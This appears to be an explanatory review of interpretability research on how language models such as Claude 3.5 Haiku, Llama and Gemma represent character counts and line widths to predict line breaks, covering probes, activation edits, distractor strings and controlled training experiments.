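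A head that used this helix for matching would point its query at the vector for the target position. Several heads instead use a query that points along the helix, toward later positions. Suppose each position turns the helix by 1°. With a matching query, the best position scores only 0.00015 higher than its neighbours, because a cosine is flat at its peak. With a query along the curve, neighbouring scores differ by about 0.017, more than a hundred times as much.

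Later tokens then score higher, but the head cannot attend to tokens after the current one. It also lowers the current token's score, so the previous token has the highest score. The sharpest previous-token head combines the results of several heads of this type.

A helix makes comparison by rotation possible, but it doesn't show that any head uses rotation. In GPT-2 small, the other method could be found only by looking at the scores of individual heads. For the line-breaking task, the evidence for rotation is the shifted match between count and width probes, since the shape of the curves alone isn't enough.

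### How the model pools the width of several lines

The largest gap in this account is still how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one limit.

The head's softmax could do some of the pooling, as it does in the aluminum prompt when the lengths are 47 and 49, but it would go wrong if one line were much shorter. For example, if a paragraph ends with a 20-character line, then 14 characters into the next paragraph, a head with an offset of six would match the short line exactly and signal that the current line is about to end, although 36 characters remain. Paying more attention to recent lines would make this mistake worse, while relying on the longest line would avoid it.

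The rewrapped prose has no paragraph breaks, so it cannot show how the model handles such a case. Some features encode how much room was left when a line ended. A boundary head could use them to lower the score of lines that ended early, but no one has shown that it does. It is also unknown how the model adjusts when the line width changes within a document, or how it allows for errors in its own count.

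## Evidence from interventions: changing a count inside the model

To test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a count to predict line breaks, researchers have to change that count inside the model and see whether the prediction changes.

A probe can read a number from a part of a network that has no effect on the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a minimal example with one input x, three hidden units and one output. The hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals x. A probe could read x from the first unit without error, but setting that unit to another value would not change the output.

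In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), clamping language models' activations along the direction for a count did not change the models' answers. The models could still have used the count through other directions.

Researchers can intervene on a subspace by removing its contents or replacing them. Removal tests whether the output depends on anything in the subspace. Replacement tests the more specific prediction that the output will change to fit the new value.

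### Removing and replacing the character count

Gurnee and colleagues removed the character count at one early layer by setting the activations' coordinates along the leading principal components of the 150 average activations to zero. They then measured the rise in loss, which shows how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. As a control, they removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Removing the count subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

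Removing a random subspace is a weak control, because a few random directions out of thousands carry little of the variation in an activation and removing them should barely affect any prediction. Comparing line breaks with other tokens is more informative. If the count subspace also carried much information about grammar or topic, removing it would make the model worse at predicting ordinary words. The result therefore supports the assumption that few other features share these dimensions.

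Removing the count subspace may still affect the line width as well. An edit that covers every token also changes the line breaks, where the model stores the width in directions weakly aligned with those for the count. If all the principal angles between the two subspaces are 76°, the edit removes only about 6% of the width's variance (cos² 76°). If the two curves share one circle out of four, it removes a quarter, possibly including the part that a boundary head uses. Some of the rise in loss could then come from damage to the width representation.

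The replacement experiment avoids this problem because it leaves the line breaks alone. Gurnee and colleagues edited only the last two tokens of the aluminum prompt, "also" and "called". At "called", where the true count is 42, they subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count c:

a → a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

This preserves the other information in the activation, such as the word's meaning. The intervention set the count at "also" six characters lower than at "called" to keep the two counts consistent. The true difference is seven characters, including the space, but an error of one character is small compared with the probes' typical error of five.

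The researchers made the edit in three neighbouring early layers, because attention heads in the layer after a single edit estimate the count again from token lengths and might undo the change. They tried a range of values for c, first with the full difference between the averages and then with only the part in the six-dimensional count subspace. Editing these six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

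Since "aluminum" needs ten characters and the limit is 50, the model should continue the line for counts up to 40 and break it from 41 onwards, although the switch should be gradual because the model's estimates are rough. This experiment alone doesn't show that the model compares the count with the length of a word, because a cruder rule, such as breaking any line that is nearly full, would also depend on the count. Making the same edits in the tin prompt would distinguish the two explanations. If the model does compare them, the switch should come between 45 and 46, because "tin" needs only five characters.

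### Replacing the characters remaining

Gurnee and colleagues repeated both tests on the number of characters remaining, which the model computes later, and got similar results. Removing the two-dimensional subspace had a large effect only before line breaks. At the last token of the aluminum prompt, replacing the average for the true number of characters remaining with the average for another number changed the model's line-break prediction. The prediction should switch between nine and ten characters remaining.

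Editing the count changes the boundary heads' input, and editing the characters remaining changes their output. Together, the results support the order of steps in the attribution graph. Measuring the characters remaining after an edit to the count would test this order further. Lowering the count from 42 to 32 should raise the number remaining from 8 to 18.

Both replacement experiments use a single prompt, so patching in other models, including Llama, is important for judging how general the results are.

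### Strings that mislead the counting heads

Gurnee and colleagues also disturbed the model's counting without editing any activations. They examined the counting heads on a wider range of text and found that some heads, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, attend to the string "@@" instead when it is present. This string is a delimiter in git diffs, which list changes to code. Code can follow it on the same line, so it makes sense to start counting at the delimiter.

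In the aluminum prompt, this behavior causes a mistake. When the researchers inserted "@@" without changing the length of the lines, the heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model became worse at predicting a line break, probably because the heads measured the line width from the wrong place. If "@@" ended 20 characters into the 49-character line, a head that counted from there would write a width of about 29. A boundary head at a count of 42 would then have no good match.

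To check whether any odd insertion would have the same effect, the researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same two positions, half of which repeated one character. On the original prompt, the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. Most strings changed this probability moderately and left the line break as the top prediction, and repeated characters were no more disruptive than mixed ones. Only a few strings disrupted the prediction strongly, including "@@", ">>", "}}" and "||", and most of these seem related to code or delimiters. The size of the effect correlated with how much a string diverted the counting heads' attention.

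The illusion also appeared when the researchers asked the model directly to compare the lengths of two texts. Inserting "@@" into one text changed the model's answer, regardless of the order of the choices. But when the part after "@@" was longer than the other text, the model correctly chose the other text as shorter. It therefore seems to estimate length mainly from what follows the "@@".

These experiments are less precise than replacing a count, because a string can affect the model in several ways. For example, it might make the model treat the passage as code and predict different words. The correlation with attention suggests that distraction plays a part. Researchers could test this by leaving the string in place and fixing the heads' attention to the pattern it had without the string. If the line-break prediction recovered, distraction would be the cause.

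An advantage of the strings is that the model computes every activation itself from a real input. Edits to a subspace lack this advantage.

### Edits that work through a dormant pathway

An edit can produce the expected output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. In the three-unit network, suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in the value for an input of 5, but only along the diagonal between the first two units. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the input had changed. The third unit, which normally carries the number, still holds 1. The patch uses variation in the first unit, which has no connection to the output, to activate the second unit, which is inactive on real inputs.

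Makelov and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. They trained a direction in the hidden units of an MLP to carry the order of the names. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

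Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, responded that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the practical examples of illusions to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The edits in Claude 3.5 Haiku are less exposed to the problem for two reasons. First, they act on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider such illusions less likely than in an MLP's hidden space. In GPT-2 small, at least three quarters of the dimensions in an MLP's hidden space have no effect on the MLP's output, so many directions there can be disconnected from it. Second, Gurnee and colleagues found their subspaces by running PCA on averages, without searching for directions that change the output.

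Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why such a search matters. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an edit add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the opposite way, and training that rewards a large effect tends to select such parts. PCA doesn't select parts by their effect on the output. They recommend copying the whole activation from another input as a reference. In the aluminum prompt, that could mean copying the activations at "also" and "called" from a version whose third line starts a few words later. These activations occur naturally and have a lower count.

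Using averages does not remove the risk entirely. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) built a small network whose decision switches when the difference between two averages is added, the same kind of edit as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For one of the two inputs, the edit switches the decision only by activating a unit that is inactive on every natural input. The edit also gives one coordinate a value of −0.5, which never occurs naturally.

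Such unnatural states are more likely when the representation of the count is curved. Take the slow circle of period 200 from earlier, and suppose the model's estimate at "called" is 47 instead of 42. Subtracting the average for 42 and adding the average for 35 gives a vector that reads as 40 and has 97% of the normal length. Adding the average for 2 instead reduces the length to 85%. On the circle that turns five times as fast, even the smaller edit leaves only 24% of the length. A modest change to the count can therefore preserve the coarse part of the representation but greatly weaken its fine detail. Setting the six coordinates directly to the average for the new count would keep the edited part on the curve.

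In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how often edits depend on hidden pathways. In four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, they planted pathways that stayed inactive on all the test prompts, and searches for effective directions readily found them. In a pronoun-gender task, planted pathways that pushed neurons outside their normal range supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of the successes.

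In the unmodified models, by contrast, at most 0.2% of successful edits using differences between averages relied on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the check can miss some hidden pathways. It detected 80–94% of the cases in which the edit worked through a planted pathway that pushed neurons outside their normal range, but at most 2.6% when the pathway used unusual combinations of normal values. It also covered only MLP neurons at the final token, so it could miss a hidden pathway through attention heads such as the boundary heads.

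### The missing test of the angle

The interventions support the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses these subspaces, but none of them changes the angle between two subspaces while keeping their contents fixed. Removal deletes a quantity, replacement changes its value, and the "@@" test changes what the heads measure. A model that stored characters remaining and next-word length at 60° to each other could respond to all of these tests as Haiku does.

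A direct test would turn one quantity towards the other without changing either value. The place to do this is after the boundary heads have computed the characters remaining but before the break-predicting features appear. In the earlier formula r·u + ℓ·v for characters remaining and next-word length, with u and v perpendicular, the edit replaces ℓ·v with

ℓ · (cos φ · v + sin φ · u)

With φ = 30°, the two directions are 60° apart. Researchers would also need to keep the activation's total length the same, because layers rescale their input.

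Later layers have learned to read the word length along v, so turning it in any direction could cause errors. The control is to turn v by the same 30° towards a direction n that is perpendicular to both u and v and that later layers hardly use. This moves the vector just as far but preserves the right angle. If the later layers keep reading along v − u, the results are:

| Change to the word-length direction | Angle to u | Reading for "aluminum" | Reading for "tin" |
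|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90° | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| 30° towards u | 60° | −4.3 | −6.2 |
| 30° away from u | 120° | 5.7 | −1.2 |
| 30° towards n | 90° | 0.7 | −3.7 |

A reading above 0.5 means the word does not fit. Only the turn towards u changes a decision here, by letting "aluminum" run past the limit. The turn away from u would cause errors with some other words. For example, a seven-character word fits in eight characters but would give a reading of 1.6.

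If the real model behaved like this, its later layers would depend on the current angle. The task itself might still not require a right angle, because layers trained on the new directions could learn a new boundary. To test this, researchers would also need to retrain the later layers separately for each angle, as with the decoders for the image-recognition networks.

Based on the distances calculated earlier, a boundary at 60° should tolerate about 30% less noise than one at 90°, so researchers should test the retrained layers with different amounts of noise. If the layers made no more mistakes at 60° than at 90° under the model's normal noise, the line-break decision would not need near-orthogonality.

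The same experiment on character count and line width should give a different result, because a boundary head reads the two through separate matrices. Rotating the width's representation towards the count's should therefore do about as much damage as rotating it towards an unrelated direction, unless the head's key matrix also responds to the count.

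## Tests in other language models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so researchers outside Anthropic can't record or edit its activations. In 2026, several teams looked for the same structures in open-weight models. They found a curve for the character count in most of the models they tried, and in one they found attention heads that compare two curves. None of them measured the angle between characters remaining and next-word length, so the evidence for near-orthogonality in the line-breaking task still comes only from Haiku.

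### Counting characters in open models

Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky of T-Tech ran the broadest of these tests. They took 1,000 web documents without line breaks, wrapped them at 150 characters, and checked how often each model's most likely next token at a wrap point contained a line break.

| Models | Line breaks predicted |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, Small to XL | 12–20% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% |
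| Pythia-410m | 64% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 39% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and larger | 61–68% |
| Gemma-3 | 64–75% |
| Gemma-2 | 71–78% |

Size alone does not explain these differences. GPT-2 XL has almost four times as many parameters as Pythia-410m but finds less than a third as many line breaks. T-Tech suspects the training data, which is plausible because a model can learn the task only from fixed-width text. But the two families also use different tokenizers and position encodings, and this comparison can't separate the possible causes.

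The scores cover only the places where a break belongs, so a model that predicted a line break after every word would get 100%. Todd and colleagues used a measure that also penalizes false alarms. For each line, they found the first point where the model predicted a break and counted how many characters short of the limit it was, allowing for the length of the next word. Llama 3.1 8B broke too early on 34% of lines, and its average error over widths up to 300 characters was 13.5 characters. When the model had only one to three earlier lines to learn the width from, the average error was 32.9 characters.

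T-Tech trained a linear probe at every layer to find the count inside the models. The error in characters in the table below is calculated from R², assuming that all counts up to 150 are equally common.

| Model | Best layer | R² of the probe | Typical error, in characters | Variance of the averages in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 16 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 17 | 95.3% |
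| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 20 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 22 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 23 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 31 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 35 | 78.8% |

In Haiku, a probe after the second layer already has a typical error of about five characters. In the open models, the most accurate probe always comes after a later layer, and its error is at least three times as large. Either these models count less precisely or they store the count in a form that a linear probe recovers poorly.

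The second explanation probably applies to some of them, because the probe scores do not match how well the models predict line breaks. The count is much easier to read from Pythia-160m than from Gemma-3-4B, yet Pythia-160m predicts only 36% of the line breaks, while every Gemma-3 model that T-Tech tested predicts at least 64%. A low R² is therefore poor evidence that a model can't count.

### One turn of a helix, or an arch

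In most of the models, the averages for the 150 counts trace a smooth curve. To describe its shape, T-Tech measured the angle of each average in the plane of the first two principal components. In Llama 3.1 8B, the angle changes in the same direction at 99% of the steps from one count to the next, and a straight-line fit gives one full turn per 155 characters. The fits for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B give almost the same period. In GPT-2, the angle changes in the same direction at only 58% of the steps.

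T-Tech also reports that the curve turns clockwise in some models and counterclockwise in others. This difference is meaningless because the sign of each principal component is arbitrary, and flipping one sign reverses the direction.

The period of 155 is also weaker evidence for a helix than it seems. It is close to the line width, as T-Tech points out, but the labels also stop at 150, and a curve can produce such a period without ever closing. Suppose the count i lies at

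(cos(πi/150), cos(2πi/150))

This curve is a U-shaped piece of a parabola, an arch that PCA tends to produce from any smoothly changing data. Its ends are far apart, yet the same fit gives a period of about 170.

Longer lines can distinguish the two shapes, because a helix with a period of 155 should begin a second turn after 155 characters. Todd and colleagues extended the counts in Llama 3.1 8B to 300 and found no second turn in the three dimensions they tracked. The share of the variance that an ideal helix explained fell from 69% to 18%. The curve might continue in other dimensions, but so far researchers have seen only a single bend in this model.

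The sparse features look more like those in Haiku. In each of three models, T-Tech picked the 20 features whose activity varied most with the count. Their peaks cover almost the whole range from 0 to 149, and many are active over only one stretch of the line. For example, one feature in Llama 3.1 8B peaks near 62. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B, the space spanned by the selected features contains nearly the whole curve.

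These experiments use a single line width, so they can't show whether the curve represents the character count or the characters remaining. If every line has a limit of 150, the two always add up to 150, so a curve for one is also a curve for the other. Testing for rotation or separation requires two quantities that vary independently, and T-Tech didn't test for either.

*Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds* (2026) fills part of this gap, although it is about finding the edges of a data set. The researchers wrapped web text at 28 widths from 15 to 150 and averaged the layer-4 activations of Pythia-2.8B and Llama 3.1 8B for every combination of count and width. The roughly 2,300 averages for each model form a surface. In Pythia-2.8B, the paper's edge detectors correctly gave higher scores to the surface's borders, which are the starts and ends of lines and the narrowest and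 widest lines.

By layer 4, the activations at ordinary tokens contain something related to the width. Otherwise, the averages for all widths would lie on one curve and the widest lines would not form a border. In Haiku, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found the width itself only at line breaks. The difference might come from an early estimate of the characters remaining, or from a crude cue such as how often line breaks occur in the preceding text.

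The researchers used the averages for every combination of count and width only to test their edge detectors. The same averages could also be used to measure the angle between count and width without the distortion from correlated labels.

### Where the curve is visible and where it matters

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked more closely at Gemma-3-4B, whose count was very hard to read with a linear probe. They wrapped *Pride and Prejudice* at widths from 30 to 80 characters and plotted the average activation for each count at several layers. In the early layers, the averages lie roughly on a line, with the high counts squeezed together at one end. A smooth spiral appears only around layers 18 to 22, which agrees with T-Tech's best layer of 18.

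However, Shabalin and Piotrowski report that the count subspace has a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5, before the spiral forms. One explanation is that the model uses the early, straighter representation to break lines and the spiral is mostly a by-product. But editing an early layer also changes what later layers compute from it, so early edits would tend to have larger effects even if the model used the spiral to break lines. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to replace the count at layer 18 or later and check whether the line break moves to the new position.

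They also found that the features that respond to ranges of counts are not just products of dictionary learning. They used a transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to imitate an MLP, and selected the eight features with the cleanest peaks at layer 20. Seven of these each matched an individual MLP neuron that peaked at the same count, so neurons in this layer also divide the line into overlapping ranges.

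Todd and colleagues ran the clearest intervention on the count in an open model. At layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, they removed the three directions along which the average activation varies most with the count. At a width of 150, this raised the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had no effect. The experiment repeats the removal experiment in Haiku, with the same weak control.

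The researchers also removed the three directions that their probes used to read an ideal helix. Surprisingly, this had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters. A probe's directions can differ from those along which the count moves the activation, so later layers can still use the count information in what remains.

Todd and colleagues then asked whether a better curve would make the model better at breaking lines. They trained a small add-on to the weights of the first six layers. The training objective was only to move the layer-5 activations closer to an ideal helix, and it did not include predicting line breaks. They repeated the training with other targets to see how much the shape mattered.

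| Training target | Average error, in characters |
|---|---|
| none (original model) | 13.5 |
| correct line breaks | 4.6 |
| ideal helix | 7.3 |
| correct count, read by a linear probe | 7.9 |
| evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
| ideal helix in three random directions | 10.6 |

Training on the helix alone gave about 70% of the improvement from training on the line breaks. This is strong evidence that the model's errors come partly from a poor count. It is much weaker evidence that the helix's shape matters, because training a linear probe to read the correct number worked almost as well. The helix reduced the error by only 0.6 characters more than the probe did, less than a tenth of the helix's total benefit.

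Moving the helix coordinates from the trained model into the original one barely helped either, reducing the error only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters, so the training must also have improved something outside those three dimensions. None of these experiments involved an attention head that compares the count with the width, so they leave the question of rotation open.

### Counting down to a target in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct

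Dunefsky and colleagues studied that comparison in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study, so this replication in a different model was not done by an independent team.

They began with a task in which the prompt states the target length. The model has to write a sentence with a given number of words and a given last word, for example ten words ending in "telescope". It almost always gets the length right for targets below 11 words, and at 24 words its median error is less than four words.

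To find where the model keeps the target length, the researchers copied activations between prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for ten words and another for six, both ending in "telescope", and the model's two answers start with the same five words. The experiment has three steps:

1. Cut off the ten-word answer after its fifth word.
2. At one layer, replace the activation at "-word" in the ten-word prompt with the activation from the six-word prompt.
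3. Measure how much this raises the score of "telescope" as the next word.

If the copied activation carries the target length, "telescope" should become a likely sixth word. Copying had this effect from about layer 4 through layer 18. So the length reaches "-word" around layer 4 and last passes from there to later tokens at layer 18.

The researchers then measured how much each head in layer 18 wrote to the sentence from "-word". Three heads stood out, which they call countdown heads:

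| Head in layer 18 | Where its output is largest |
|---|---|
| 28 | fairly early in the sentence |
| 24 | from the middle onwards |
| 30 | just before the end |

The heads' combined output grows smoothly and peaks just before the target length, whatever that length is. This resembles how Haiku's boundary heads divide the computation. But Dunefsky and colleagues selected their heads by output size, which doesn't prove that the model would miss the target without them.

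### A target length the prompt never states

In the line-breaking task, the model has to infer the limit. For a comparable test, Dunefsky and colleagues wrote prompts with several random strings of equal length, each enclosed in backticks. The model had to work out where the next string should end.

The researchers again copied activations between prompts, this time to test whether the closing backticks hold the length. The first two strings in one prompt had 30, 40 or 50 characters, and those in the other had between 10 and 24. They replaced the activations at the first prompt's two closing backticks with those from the second, then checked where the model predicted the end of a third string. The model predicted an end close to the shorter length, almost as accurately as if it had read the shorter strings.

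The model therefore stores the length at the closing backtick, as Haiku does at the line break. But the experiment replaced whole activations, so it doesn't show which directions the model uses to store the length.

The countdown heads read both kinds of target in nearly the same form. In this model, groups of eight attention heads share a key matrix K, and all three countdown heads belong to the same group. The researchers computed the group's keys at "-word", at the closing backticks and at the markers that close DNA sequences. For each length in one kind of prompt, they found the length in another kind with the most similar key. The matched lengths lay close to a straight line, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97.

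A sentence of n words has about the same key as a string of m·n characters, where m is a fixed conversion rate between the units. The model puts lengths in words, characters and DNA letters on a common scale before the heads compare them with the current position, so the heads do not need a separate mechanism for each unit.

The comparison takes place between the keys and the queries. Dunefsky and colleagues used random strings of 5 to 49 characters and recorded the key at the end of the second string and the queries at every position in the third. They subtracted each set's average from it so that a shared constant could not create the match. Both sets lie on curves. For heads 24 and 30, a query is most similar to the key for a length equal to the current position, while for head 28 the best match is a somewhat longer length. The cosine similarities also show the same ringing as in Haiku.

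This is good evidence that the two curves align inside the heads. It is less direct evidence for rotation, because the researchers did not report how well the curves match in the residual stream, before Q and K act on them. Some of the alignment could already exist there.

The shared keys provide some evidence of rotation. The three heads read the same activation at the current token and compare it with the same keys, so head 28's different offset can come only from its query matrix. That matrix must rotate the position curve by a different amount than the other two heads' matrices do.

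The study covers only the current position and the target length, which are represented at different tokens, as character count and line width are in Haiku. It does not test whether the model keeps different quantities in separate subspaces.

### Countdowns in ordinary text

To find other uses of the countdown heads, Dunefsky and colleagues built probes from the attention output of layer 18. The probe for two words remaining, for instance, was the average output over all tokens two words from the end of a sentence, minus the average over all other tokens. They ran the probes on 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large text collection, and on 5,000 chat conversations.

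The probes responded near the end of many sequences with a predictable length:

- tweets quoted in news articles, which usually have a limit of 280 characters
- SHA-256 hashes, which have 64 hexadecimal digits
- DNA sequences that follow others of the same length
- series of coin tosses and numbers rounded to a given precision
- cells in text tables padded to equal width
- haikus, where the response was strongest at the line break after the second line

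The tweets are the most interesting case because nothing in the articles marks where a tweet begins, so the model has to recognize a tweet before it can infer a limit. A language model summarized the passages with strong responses, and the researchers chose the interesting ones by hand. The list therefore shows how varied the responses are, but not how often the probes respond to text without any countdown. The probes also use the output of the whole attention layer, so heads other than the three countdown heads may contribute.

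Models' activations also contain some information about the length of their own answers. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict a response's length before the model had written any of it. On ordinary questions and problems, the probes' average error was 57% to 88% of the error from always guessing the median length. In Llama 3.1 8B, pushing activations along the probe's direction made answers to maths problems longer, and pushing the other way made them shorter.

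The estimate can also change partway through an answer. In Qwen3-4B, it rose by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", which often comes before a correction. Merzouk and colleagues point out that the probe may simply have learned to give weight to that word. Each of their probes fits a single direction, so the results are equally consistent with a straight line or a gentle curve and do not test rotation or separation.

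### Bracket depth, indentation, tables and magnitude

Other numbers that models track may have similar geometry. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) studies four in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B: how deeply a bracket is nested, how far a line of Python is indented, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of a number in text.

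For every attention head, they projected the average activation for each value through the query matrix Q and calculated two scores. The twist score compares the distances between the averages before and after the projection:

twist = 1 − correlation(distances in the residual stream, distances between queries)

The ordinality score measures how well the queries preserve the order of the values. It is the absolute rank correlation between the values and the queries' positions along their first principal component. A score of 1 means the order is perfectly preserved.

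The largest twist scores were:

| Quantity | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.033 | 0.060 | 0.131 |
| Indentation | 0.214 | 0.331 | 0.803 |
| Table row | 0.215 | 0.135 | 0.237 |
| Magnitude | 0.210 | 0.288 | 0.724 |

In Qwen3-4B, the heads with the most twist kept the indentation levels roughly in order, with ordinality scores of at least 0.77, but not the magnitudes, which scored 0.23 or less. Bassi and Tomar conclude that the model handles indentation, but not magnitude, with the kind of geometric computation found in Haiku. They report that the twist in Qwen3-4B is four to ten times that in the Gemma models, but their own figures give a ratio between 2.4 and 3.8.

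A more serious problem is that the twist score can't detect rotation. A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so a head that only rotated a curve would have a twist of 0. A low score is therefore compatible with the comparison that Haiku's boundary heads make. A high score means that a head distorts the arrangement of values by stretching or dropping dimensions. For example, if four values lie at the corners of a square and the head keeps only the horizontal coordinate, the twist is 0.5.

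The ordinality score has a similar limitation, because it measures order along a straight line. Nine magnitudes evenly spaced in order around a circle could score anywhere from 0 to about 0.77, depending on the direction PCA found. The low scores for magnitude might partly reflect a curve, although Bassi and Tomar saw no clear order in their plots either. With only six indentation levels, a random order would reach 0.77 about one time in ten.

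Both scores also use only a head's queries, but a comparison needs keys as well, and the study does not examine which keys the queries match. Even a perfect result would show how a head transforms one quantity but would not show that it aligns two quantities.

The bracket results are also hard to interpret because a probe for bracket depth mostly learned peculiarities of its training text. It was right on more than 99% of its training examples but only 53–57% of new ones. Bassi and Tomar report that the first principal component holds more than 90% of the variance of the averages, and say this repeats the curve in Haiku. But that much variance in one component suggests a nearly straight line, while the character count in Haiku needs six components to reach 95%.

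In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction, while the average for depth 0 points elsewhere. The main component may therefore mostly distinguish text inside brackets from text outside them, rather than arrange the depths along a line.

Bassi and Tomar attribute the differences between tasks to how easily the model can get the value from a single token. They argue that attention heads don't need to construct bracket depth or table column because the token itself determines them. But an opening bracket is the same token at depth 1 and depth 5, and the same vertical bar separates every pair of columns. In both cases, the model has to combine information from earlier tokens, as it does when it counts characters.

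Their interventions are sound but test only how the information is stored. The researchers replaced the part of an activation in the three main directions for a quantity with the same part from a token with a different value. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, this reduced the accuracy of the indentation probe from 95% to 28%, while replacing three random directions changed almost nothing. This shows that the information is concentrated in a few dimensions, but the researchers did not check whether the edit changed the model's own predictions.

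The table task would have been a good test of separation, since a cell's row and column vary independently. Bassi and Tomar computed one subspace for rows and another for columns but did not report the angle between them.

### What has been repeated where

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B are good candidates for the missing test of near-orthogonality. The character count can be read from both models' activations, both have public feature dictionaries, and Gemma-2-9B gets 78% of line breaks right. Researchers could compute the principal angles between the subspaces for characters remaining and next-token length in the late layers of either model.

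The table lists the evidence for each part of the account. "Not tested" means that the researchers did not check that part, not that they found a negative result.

| Study | Model | Curve for one quantity | Comparison of two curves in a head | Edits that change the output | Separation of two quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | yes | yes, with a measured shift | yes, within small subspaces | plots and a classifier, but no angle |
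| T-Tech | seven open models | yes, but weak in GPT-2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| *Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds* | Pythia-2.8B, Llama 3.1 8B | yes, as a surface over count and width | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Gemma-3-4B | yes, from about layer 18 | not tested | yes, mainly in early layers | not tested |
| Todd and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | yes, a single turn | not tested | yes, by removal and by training | not tested |
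| Dunefsky and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | yes, in keys and queries | yes, but only measured inside the heads | yes, by copying whole activations | not tested |
| Merzouk and colleagues | several open models | a single direction | not tested | yes, by steering | not tested |
| Bassi and Tomar | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-4B | unclear, with some nearly straight lines | query side only | probes only | not tested |

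## Controlled training: when separate subspaces form

To find out why a model would separate two quantities, researchers can train small models on artificial data whose hidden parts they control. *Transformers learn factored representations* does this with five hidden parts. The researchers calculated in advance how many dimensions a trained model should use, so the result tests their theory.

### What the past reveals about a hidden part

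Suppose a machine has three hidden states, A, B and C, and prints one symbol per step. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.7 or moves to one of the other two with probability 0.15 each. It then prints the symbol for its new state with probability 0.6, or the symbol for one of the other two states with probability 0.2 each.

An observer who sees only the symbols starts with probabilities of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for the three states. After one A these become (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and after a second A about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13). This list, called the predictive vector, contains all the information in the past symbols that helps predict later ones, because two histories that lead to the same list also lead to the same probabilities for all later symbols. The three numbers add to 1, so only two of them can vary freely.

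Five such machines running side by side have 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states. A joint code stores a probability for every combination, which takes 242 dimensions. A factored code stores a separate list of probabilities for each machine, which takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

The factored code loses no information if the machines' states are conditionally independent given the symbols seen so far. Learning the state of one machine would then reveal nothing more about the others, and the probability of any combination of states would be the product of their separate probabilities.

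If an observer knows that two coins match, the possibilities are two heads or two tails, with a 50% chance of each. Separate lists of each coin's probabilities lose this link, because they give each coin a 50% chance of heads, just as they would if the coins were unrelated.

Observations can also create a link. If someone tosses two unrelated coins and reports that at least one shows heads, then tails on one coin implies heads on the other. Conversely, two machines can be conditionally independent even when one influences the other, as long as the influence passes entirely through symbols the observer can see.

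The theorem concerns how each token changes the observer's beliefs. Let T(x) be the table of probabilities for moving from one hidden state to another while printing token x. Suppose that for every token this table splits into a product with one factor per part:

T(x) = T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x) ⊗ … ⊗ T₅(x)

Beliefs about the parts then stay independent if they start out independent, and a linear map turns the joint code into five lists in perpendicular subspaces without losing information.

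This theorem allows the subspaces to be perpendicular but doesn't require it. If two of them were tilted to 60°, the subspaces would still use ten dimensions in total, and a later layer could still recover every list with a corrected readout. The theorem therefore explains why the dimensions might add up, but the right angles need another explanation.

### Five parts in one stream of tokens

Three of the experiment's five parts were machines of the kind just described. The other two were processes that a single quantum bit can generate. These print one of four symbols instead of three and have no finite set of hidden states, but their predictive vectors also have two free numbers.

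At each step, the researchers combined the five symbols into one token. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations, and a start-of-sequence marker brings the vocabulary to 433. The model received only integers, with no indication that each stood for five symbols. It had four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream, and it was trained only to predict the next token.

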